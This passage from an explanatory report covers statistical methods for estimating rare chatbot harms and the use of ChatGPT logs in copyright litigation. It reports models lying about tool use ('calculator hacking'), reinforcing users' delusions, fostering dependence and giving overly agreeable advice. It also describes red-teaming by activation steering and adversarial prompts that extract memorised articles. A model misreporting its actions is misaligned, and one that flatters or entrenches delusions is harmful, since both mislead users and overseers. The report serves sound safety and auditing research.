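where ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's conversations are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if they are all harmful or all harmless. Suppose the 5 million records had come from 250,000 users, with 20 conversations each, and ρ was 0.3. The design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The sample would then be only as informative as about 746,000 separately drawn records, and its margin would be 29%, worse than Anthropic's proposal.

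That value of ρ is a pessimistic illustration. For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that another of a user's conversations is harmful, given that one is. A value of 0.3 is conceivable for people who come back every day to discuss the same delusion, but it seems far too high for lyric requests. In the earlier example, where 1% of users bear all the risk, 1 in 500 of those users' conversations is harmful, so ρ is about 0.002 and the design effect for 20 conversations is 1.04. If 0.1% of users bear all the risk, ρ is about 0.02 and the design effect is 1.38. Repeat users therefore weaken a sample much only when the harm is very heavily clustered.

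To estimate ρ, investigators need to know which conversations belong to the same person. Sharma and colleagues studied unlinked conversations, which protects privacy but leaves out that information. As a compromise in the Concord case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic replace other people's usernames with anonymous labels, as long as each label stayed linked to that user's prompts and outputs.

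### When the grader makes mistakes

Few investigators can read 5 million exchanges, so they usually need a classifier or a language model to do most of the grading. When the harm is rare, even a very accurate grader can produce an estimate that is far too high. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful exchanges (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 300 of the 5 million exchanges are harmful, it will catch 270 of them but also flag about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 5% of its 5,270 flags are correct, and anyone who counts them all as harmful will report a rate nearly 18 times too high.

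If investigators know the grader's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (q − f) / (s − f)

where q is the share of records the grader flags, s is its sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. In this example q is 0.1054%, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.006%. But the result is extremely sensitive to f. An analyst who believes that f is 0.09% instead of 0.1% will get a rate almost three times too high, and one who believes it is 0.11% will get a rate below zero. To know f precisely enough to keep the error from this source within 10% of the true rate, the analyst would need about 132 million harmless records with correct labels, more than 25 times the whole sample.

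Having people read the 5,270 flagged records is much easier. If they find the 270 real hits, dividing 270 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives the right total of 300. Investigators can estimate sensitivity by running the grader on examples they already know to be harmful. If it catches 180 out of 200, its sensitivity is 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. The test examples have to resemble the harm in the sample, because a grader that recognizes complete song lyrics may miss a verse with a few words changed.

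Investigators who don't trust the sensitivity figure can also check some of the records that the grader didn't flag. This is stratified sampling again, with flagged and unflagged records as the strata. Suppose reviewers can read 20,000 records. They read all 5,270 flagged records and a random 14,730 of the rest. They will probably find no harmful records in the unflagged sample, since the grader missed only 30 among almost 5 million. But by the rule of three, they can't rule out about 1,000 missed harmful records. They have found 270 harmful records, but the total could be as high as about 1,290.

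That result is much more useful to a plaintiff trying to prove that a harm happened hundreds of times than to a company trying to prove that it is rare. It also assumes that the human readers are right. Readers can check song lyrics against the published text, but the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress for OpenAI disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time.

### Making rare replies more common

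Because developers control the model, they can also use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version that misbehaves more often, then adjust the results to estimate how often the real model misbehaves.

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered version gives it half the time. In 500 attempts, the altered version gives the reply about 250 times. The real model is 5,000 times less likely to give it, so each of these replies is counted as 1/5,000 of a reply. The total is 0.05 replies in 500 attempts, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate. The real model itself would probably not have given the reply in 500 attempts.

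Real models can give many different harmful replies, each with its own weight. If reply x has probability p(x) under the real model and q(x) under the altered model, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the total number of replies drawn from the altered model. On average, it is correct for any altered model that can produce every harmful reply the real model can. It can still be unstable if the altered model almost never produces a harmful reply that the real model gives fairly often, because that reply will have an enormous weight when it does turn up.

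*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied this idea to prompts, choosing those more likely to trigger a particular output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied it to the replies to a single prompt. The researchers subtracted a model's average internal activity on safe examples from its average on harmful ones. Adding this difference while the model generates text makes harmful replies more common. To keep the weights on the sampled replies from varying too much, they blended the altered model's probabilities with the original model's, or let the altered model write only the start of each reply.

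Researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling gave similar estimates of each request's probability of getting a harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

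Another model graded the replies, so false positives matter here too. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful reply to 63% of requests, with 10,000 draws per request. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the grader was more accurate than that, at least on that model's replies. Most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore probably real, but claims about events this rare depend heavily on the grader's accuracy.

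A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor predictor of how often harm occurs in real use. The same researchers found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Importance sampling requires the probability of each reply under both versions of the model, so an outside auditor who can only type into a chatbot can't use it.

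### Forecasting failures before release

Before a release, a developer may have a thousand test prompts and expect a hundred million real ones. Under the rule of three, a thousand tests with no failures can't rule out hundreds of thousands of failures in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test by estimating the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad reply, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt that fails 1 time in 1,000 is more worrying than one that fails 1 time in a billion, even if both pass the test.

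They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts. Suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Their method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The next exponents are then about 2.7 and 1.8, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should produce a bad reply about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

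The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They plot these against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. This method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of random quantity, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel pattern, gives a straight line on this plot. The researchers give reasons to expect that pattern here, but it remains an assumption.

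Most of the misuse tests used four versions of Claude and prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was less accurate and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

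These forecasts were good on the whole, but some of the errors must have been huge. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by a factor of ten at most, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the true probabilities were very small, so even an error that large could be tiny in absolute terms, but it would still matter for a model that answers billions of prompts.

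In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence containing dangerous instructions, because that takes little computation, but models can express the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

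They also found that the forecast chance of at least one bad reply across all the prompts can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. A developer who fixes only the worst prompts may therefore leave much of the risk in place.

The forecasts assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is probably their biggest weakness for predicting harm to a population. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past conversations or a small trial release. But attackers change their methods when a prompt fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of test prompts, because checking them against billions of prompts would have been too expensive.

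*Estimating Tail Risks* builds on this work by using importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful reply, rather than relying on a single sentence, which was one of the main shortcuts in the earlier method. It reports accurate predictions of average and worst-case risk on untested prompts, but developers still need test prompts that resemble what their users will type.

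## What can stored conversations reveal?

A company that has released a chatbot can see what people type into it, because it stores millions of real conversations as logs. Investigators can count the harmful replies in a sample of logs. They can also feed an old conversation back into a model to see what else it might have written. Both methods depend on what the company recorded, and few people outside the company see the logs.

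### From logs to a rate

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude shows how researchers estimate a harm rate from logs. They drew their sample from consumer conversations on Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. That week may not represent the rest of the year, and the results don't carry over to ChatGPT, which behaves differently and attracts different users.

To protect privacy, the researchers saw only totals and summaries of the conversations. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read the conversations, describe the relevant behavior in each one, group similar descriptions and summarize each group. The summaries include quotations that illustrate a pattern without copying anyone's words.

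A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The researchers divided the number of conversations at each level by the total of 1.5 million. Their rate of 0.076% for severe potential to distort beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations.

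Finally, they compared the graders with people. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that contained anything moderate or severe, which probably makes the published rates a little low. Opus's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader could pass it while rating every moderate conversation as severe.

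The researchers analyzed about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, so moderate cases probably outnumbered severe ones by about five to one. If Opus had wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the conversations it rated severe would actually be moderate. The study's confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error, and Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

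### What a log must record

The dated text of a conversation is enough to establish what a user saw. To explain why the chatbot wrote it, investigators also need whatever the company's software added to the user's question.

| Item in the log | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and any test group the user was in | Which of several systems with the same name wrote the reply |
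| System prompt | Whether the company's instructions encouraged the reply |
| Memory and custom instructions, as the model received them | Whether something the user said months earlier shaped the reply |
| Retrieved pages and results from tools | Whether a false statement came from a website or from the model |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Whether the reply was typical or a rare draw |

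Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his neighbors are spying on him. From the text of stored conversations alone, an investigator can prove that he received this reply and count how many other users received similar ones. But the investigator can't tell whether the model introduced the idea or took it from a saved note about something the man had said earlier.

A chatbot's saved memories about a user are easy to lose because they keep changing. Wang and colleagues invited people in their field study to copy their saved ChatGPT memories into a survey, and asked them not to edit those memories until the study ended. An investigator who collects a user's saved memories a year after a harmful reply will get the current ones, which may not have existed when the reply was given.

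Replay means running a logged conversation again, on the same or another model. Replies can vary even with a complete log and the temperature set to zero, so replay recovers a range of likely replies and may not reproduce the one the user got. If a log contains a dangerous answer that appears only twice in a thousand replays, the user still received it, and the low count suggests only that the user was unlucky.

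### Replay as a forecast

OpenAI uses replay to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as reinforcing delusions or lying about using tools. After the release, the researchers graded the new model's real conversations in the same way to check their forecasts. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

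In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues replayed one reply per conversation. They pointed out that nobody can replay a whole conversation faithfully, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something different next. This matters most for harms that build up slowly. If an old model spent fifty turns agreeing with a user's delusion, the new model takes over a conversation that the old one helped to write, so the replay can't show whether the new model would have let the delusion develop.

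When the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that its models have handled badly before, got 7 right. Replay was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories, and did no better on average.

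The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have matched the real rates, and this one's failure to do so accounted for most of the largest errors across all the categories. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had the model and the logs, so an outsider with only a transcript should expect to do worse.

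Replay is harder still when a model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using a language model to simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the original results, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to the network. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When the simulator didn't have the extra material, that happened only 11.6% of the time.

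### Changing one thing at a time

Investigators can also change a single part of the input and compare the replies. This method, called counterfactual replay, can test whether something in a user's profile affects the replies that user gets.

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI looked for bias linked to users' names. They took the opening messages of 1.1 million English-language ChatGPT conversations and generated two replies to each, one as if the user had a typically male name and one as if the user had a typically female name. A language model then judged whether each pair of replies fitted a harmful stereotype. Because replies vary by chance, some pairs will fit a stereotype even if the name has no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fitted it.

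For example, suppose a student asks for project ideas and ChatGPT suggests either education or engineering. If men and women each get education half the time, then in 25% of random pairs of one woman and one man, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse. The net rate is the difference between these shares, which is zero. If women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the shares are 36% and 16%, for a net rate of 20%.

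The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random prompts, but it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, on requests to write a story. When the researchers told the grader which group received each reply, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. To protect privacy, the researchers had people check the grader only on public conversations. People's ratings matched the grader's closely on gender and less closely on race.

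This method can't detect bias triggered by a user's writing style or choice of topic, because those stay the same when the name changes. But it has become a routine check. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the safety reports published with those models, each had a section on first-person fairness. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) objects that names may not be comparable inputs, because how common a name is and how many tokens it takes up can also affect a model's behavior. A difference between two names therefore isn't necessarily due to gender or race.

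Jain and colleagues tested memory in a similar way, using logged conversations from their 38 students, who had asked an average of 90 questions each. They had several models give advice on ten personal conflicts in which the user was in the wrong. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile drawn from a student's conversation raised its share of overly agreeable answers by about 45 percentage points, but giving it the conversation itself raised the share by only 12. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the personal details. A log without that instruction would therefore omit what may be the main cause.

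They also gave the models unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, and Gemini still became about 9 points more agreeable. Anyone who only compared replies with memory on and off might therefore blame the user's stored details for an effect that partly comes from having more text to process.

### What the developers have counted

Some of the figures developers publish describe the condition of users, others describe the model's behavior, and a few come close to describing an injury.

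OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 mainly describe users. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, respectively.

OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error for these estimates, and it said its detection system accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. The 0.15% of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while OpenAI's figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so we can't use the two figures to work out how many such messages each person sends.

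OpenAI reported only relative improvements in the model's behavior in real use. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, which could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

Williams and colleagues later published actual rates for two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March 2026. The table compares these rates with the rates for users' condition and with the findings from Claude.

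| Researchers | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | User's condition |
| OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | User's condition |
| Sharma and colleagues | About 0.3% of conversations show severe vulnerability | User's condition |
| Williams and colleagues | 5.2 replies per 100,000 reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | Model's conduct |
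| Williams and colleagues | 3.7 replies per 100,000 give unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | Model's conduct |
| Williams and colleagues | 32.1 replies per 100,000 encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot | Model's conduct |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% of conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs | Model's conduct |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% of conversations show signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | Possible injury |
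| Sharma and colleagues | 0.018% of conversations show signs that the user acted against their own values | Possible injury |

OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, or 10 per 100,000, and Williams and colleagues found 5.2 replies per 100,000 that reinforce delusions and similar beliefs. These figures don't show that ChatGPT fails about half the time when a user shows such signs, because they come from different months, models and groups of users, and use different definitions. To get a failure rate, researchers would have to find the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania and grade the replies to them.

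The rates for conduct also rest on few cases. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, 5.2 per 100,000 is about 36 cases, which gives a margin of error of roughly a third. The rate for harmful dependence is more reliable because it rests on about 225 cases. It more than doubled from 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, although replay had forecast a slight fall. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 caused the increase. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt.

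A model can fail far more often on a deliberately difficult test than in ordinary use. On prompts OpenAI had selected from earlier failures, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm 1.3% of the time, roughly 350 times its rate in real use. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures on selected prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in real use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000. The GPT-5.5 system card includes estimates from a more representative sample of users' conversations as well as the selected prompts.

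The scales in the Claude study do not always separate the model's conduct from the user's condition. The scale for beliefs rates what Claude does, but the scales for moral judgments and actions depend heavily on what the user does, such as repeatedly handing decisions to Claude. A high score for judgments or actions could mean that Claude behaved badly or that the user was already very dependent.

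The figures for possible injury come from what users wrote in the same conversation, such as "I regretted it instantly" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. No doctor or relative confirmed any of these cases. Sharma and colleagues consider the figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to tell Claude, and people who adopt a false belief often don't realize it.

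To look for a trend, the researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Replaying the same conversations with older and newer models could help separate a change in Claude from a change in its users.

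### Can anyone check the company's figures?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which conversations to include, what to count as harm and whether to publish the results, and each choice could hide a problem. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. People may well use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

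What counts as a violation can also change after the results are in. The GPT-5.5 system card reports a score of 0.868 on a test of hateful content, where 1 would mean no violations. OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. This explanation is plausible, but readers can't inspect the replies to check it.

On the other hand, the companies have published some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that users rated potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average, and it released its grading instructions so that others could apply them to different chatbots. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a mistake that favored their method, and they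 corrected it. Public registration makes it harder to drop a bad forecast quietly, but it doesn't show whether the company left out important conversations.

The best defense of company research is that nobody else sees so much real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well outsiders could predict misalignment without private logs in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to the release of their conversations. For three recent models, the resulting misalignment rates were on average within about a factor of three of the rates in real use.

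Public conversations such as those in WildChat can be used to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to compare similar models with much confidence. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat correctly identified the better of two models in 64% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. Errors were far larger for failures connected with tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, so the dataset is also poorly suited to studying delusions that develop over weeks. Measuring the accuracy of the public data required OpenAI's private data.

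Donated conversations can fill some of these gaps. *MemUse* (2026) provides 1,872 sessions from 40 people who used a chatbot over four months, under seven known memory conditions, and rated their satisfaction. This gives outsiders the long histories and memory settings that WildChat lacks. But participants shared only what they were comfortable making public, so the most private conversations are probably missing.

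Other researchers study logs of conversations that went wrong, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues did in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). If people donate their logs because a chatbot harmed them, investigators can learn how the harm developed but not how common it is. An outsider could also test a company's grader by running it on such logs and counting how many known cases it misses.

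Outside auditors could do more if a company let them work inside its systems. They could draw their own random sample, include the kinds of conversations the company left out, and publish only totals. They could also check Opus's ratings. By reading a random 200 of the roughly 1,140 conversations that Opus rated as severe, they could estimate the share that deserved the rating to within about 7 percentage points. Finding the severe cases that Opus missed would take far more reading.

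These are some of the most private conversations Anthropic holds, and its researchers say they viewed no user data without permission. To read them, auditors would need the users' consent or some legal authority, such as the court orders that music publishers obtained for Claude's records.

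## What happened when chat logs became evidence in court?

News organizations suing OpenAI have obtained court orders for 20 million conversations and then another 88 million, far more than the music publishers got from Anthropic. Experts for both sides searched the first 20 million and found similar, tiny amounts of copied text. Much of the remaining dispute is about conversations that OpenAI deleted, replaced or redacted before the plaintiffs could search them.

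The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Daily News and seven sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), The Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis brought similar cases. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission and of letting ChatGPT repeat the text to users, which both sides call regurgitation. The cases are part of *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, in a federal court in Manhattan. Sidney Stein is the district judge, and Ona Wang is the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence.

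### The chats that users deleted

In January 2025 the plaintiffs told the court that OpenAI was deleting logs that might contain their articles. Judge Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. Her *Order* (2025) of May 13 required OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on.

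She was concerned that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the conversation afterwards. If they did, the experts would underestimate the amount of copying, no matter how many of the logs OpenAI kept they searched.

OpenAI suggested a way to check this in its June *Proposed Order re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025). It would draw two random samples of 5 million records each, using the formula from the Concord case. The first would come from all conversations users in the United States had with the relevant models between April 14 and May 14, 2025. The second would leave out deleted conversations and Temporary Chats. OpenAI would search the users' prompts in both samples for the names and web domains of the plaintiffs' publications and for the word "paywall", then give the plaintiffs only the number of hits. If the samples didn't differ materially, Judge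 Wang would lift the preservation order.

This design protects privacy well, since nobody outside OpenAI would read any chats. But it is a weak test for rare search terms, because the first sample mixes deleted chats with ordinary ones. Suppose 10% of conversations are deleted or temporary, and a term appears in 120 per million of those and 60 per million of the rest. The first sample would have about 330 hits and the second about 300, a gap that chance could easily produce. If OpenAI had instead drawn 5 million records from only the deleted and temporary chats, the comparison would have been about 600 hits to 300.

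The search terms also measure interest in a newspaper rather than copying from it. A chat asking who owns the Daily News would count as a hit, but one where the user pastes in half an article and asks ChatGPT to continue it might not.

OpenAI did carry out a comparison. In their July 2026 request for sanctions, the news organizations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe how OpenAI searched its most recent logs for a "spoliation sampling exercise" that Judge Wang had ordered. (Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence.) The result is redacted in the public version of the filing, so the public can't tell whether people deleted the chats that mattered most. The share of all conversations that OpenAI had deleted by March 2025 is also redacted.

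### Twenty million complete conversations

The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted as a first step. They said OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025).

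OpenAI objected that nearly all of these chats had nothing to do with the case. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), the company wrote that even the plaintiffs expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to support their claim. *OpenAI slams court order* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that the company also pointed out that each log is a complete conversation with several prompts and replies. A whole conversation can reveal much more about a person than one question. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI argued that no court would let someone suing Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

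The plaintiffs replied in a November 12 letter that the privacy argument was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Judge Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but upheld her order. Judge Stein affirmed it on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he held that people have a weaker privacy interest in chats they voluntarily share with a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way to share evidence.

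The judges rejected a compromise in which OpenAI would search the logs itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The compromise would have exposed far fewer users, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search. Reading 20,000 of the remaining chats would have been a poor check on that search, because even if none contained copying, the rule of three would allow for about 3,000 missed cases. Planting copied passages in the logs and counting how many the search found would have been a better check. With the full sample, the plaintiffs could run their own searches with their own definitions of copying, and several of their experts did.

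In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Experts could compare these logs with later ones to help show what the filter does, but they would still have to allow for other changes in ChatGPT and its users over the same period.

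But the older logs can't replace the 20 million. The plaintiffs say the older logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web as it answered. OpenAI called them unrepresentative and incomplete when it opposed handing them over.

### What the experts found

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that in September 2026 all sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is available when the important facts aren't in dispute. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched the 20 million logs for the plaintiffs' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation. It also gives rates from the plaintiffs' experts. The last column converts each rate into a number of logs.

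| Whose expert | Rate of regurgitation, according to OpenAI | Equivalent in 20 million logs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| CIR | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The Intercept's rate would imply 0.4 of a conversation if it were a share of conversations, so it must have a different denominator. The Intercept's expert may have divided by the number of replies, which is larger because each log contains several. So the rates are not strictly comparable with one another, or with those from the Concord case, where each record is one prompt and one reply. Even so, the experts for the Times and the Daily News papers came very close to OpenAI's figure.

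Twenty-four matches in 20 million is a rate of 1.2 per million, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The highest plausible rate is more than twice the lowest, even though the sample is large. The margin of error is about 40%. With 1,200 matches, it would have been about 6%.

From this result, OpenAI can say that 99.9999% of conversations contained no verbatim copying, while the plaintiffs can say that ten billion conversations at the same rate would contain about 12,000 copies, with a plausible range of roughly 7,700 to 17,900. The plaintiffs could also object that the denominator includes conversations about topics such as recipes or spreadsheets, where most users have no reason to receive a newspaper article. If a hypothetical 10,000 of the 20 million conversations were about the plaintiffs' articles, the rate among those would be 0.24%.

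The copied passages were also short. According to OpenAI, the longest the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. A count like this depends on how many consecutive words an expert requires for a match, and leaves out close paraphrases. OpenAI argues that summaries of facts don't infringe copyright, and quotes an earlier ruling by Judge Stein that works aren't substantially similar when they share only facts and ideas.

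OpenAI reported a similar rate for the book authors in the same litigation. At most 0.00007% of logs contained regurgitated text from their books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

### Asking ChatGPT for the articles

Few people ask ChatGPT for old news stories, so chat logs contain little evidence of what happens when someone does. OpenAI's expert therefore picked 710 of the plaintiffs' works at random, submitted prompts about them and collected more than 68,000 outputs. According to OpenAI, none contained regurgitation.

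How much this proves depends on what counts as one trial. If the 68,000 outputs are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.0044% of outputs. But each work has about 96 outputs on average, and these may well not be independent, because a model that hasn't memorized an article can't recite it however often someone asks. If each work counts as one trial, the upper limit is 3/710, or about 0.42% of works.

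The plaintiffs' works number more than 10.8 million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, so the experiment can't rule out that similar prompts would produce copied text from about 45,000 of them. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of the works were in the training data. A random sample of 710 works would include about 414 of those, so the upper limit for works OpenAI trained on would rise to about 0.7%.

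Both sides also tried to force regurgitation with adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model produce output it shouldn't. OpenAI's expert chose one work at random from each of 19 publications and submitted more than 9,400 prompts. ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of the text. Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, including on models that aren't public and with settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't change. OpenAI says these experts extracted parts of less than 2.6% of those plaintiffs' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each work they partly extracted.

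OpenAI presents these figures as proof that even extreme methods recover very little. The number of articles may still be large, since 2.6% of the 6,030,928 that the Times says OpenAI infringed would be about 157,000. The plaintiffs' 250 million prompts may also have been a less thorough test than they appear, because they average about 23 for each of the 10.8 million works, while OpenAI's expert used nearly 500 per work. OpenAI's expert also recovered more text per work than the plaintiffs' experts, whose average was about 0.1% if they got 4.4% of the text from 2.6% of the works and nothing from the rest. More prompts per article might have produced more copying, though nineteen works are too few to support a firm comparison.

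Both sides' adversarial tests show what OpenAI's models can reproduce when someone tries hard to make them. That matters to the claim that the models contain the plaintiffs' text, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive copied articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI has also demanded the prompts behind the examples in the Times's original complaint, since a few striking copies are weaker evidence if they took thousands of attempts.

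### The request for sanctions

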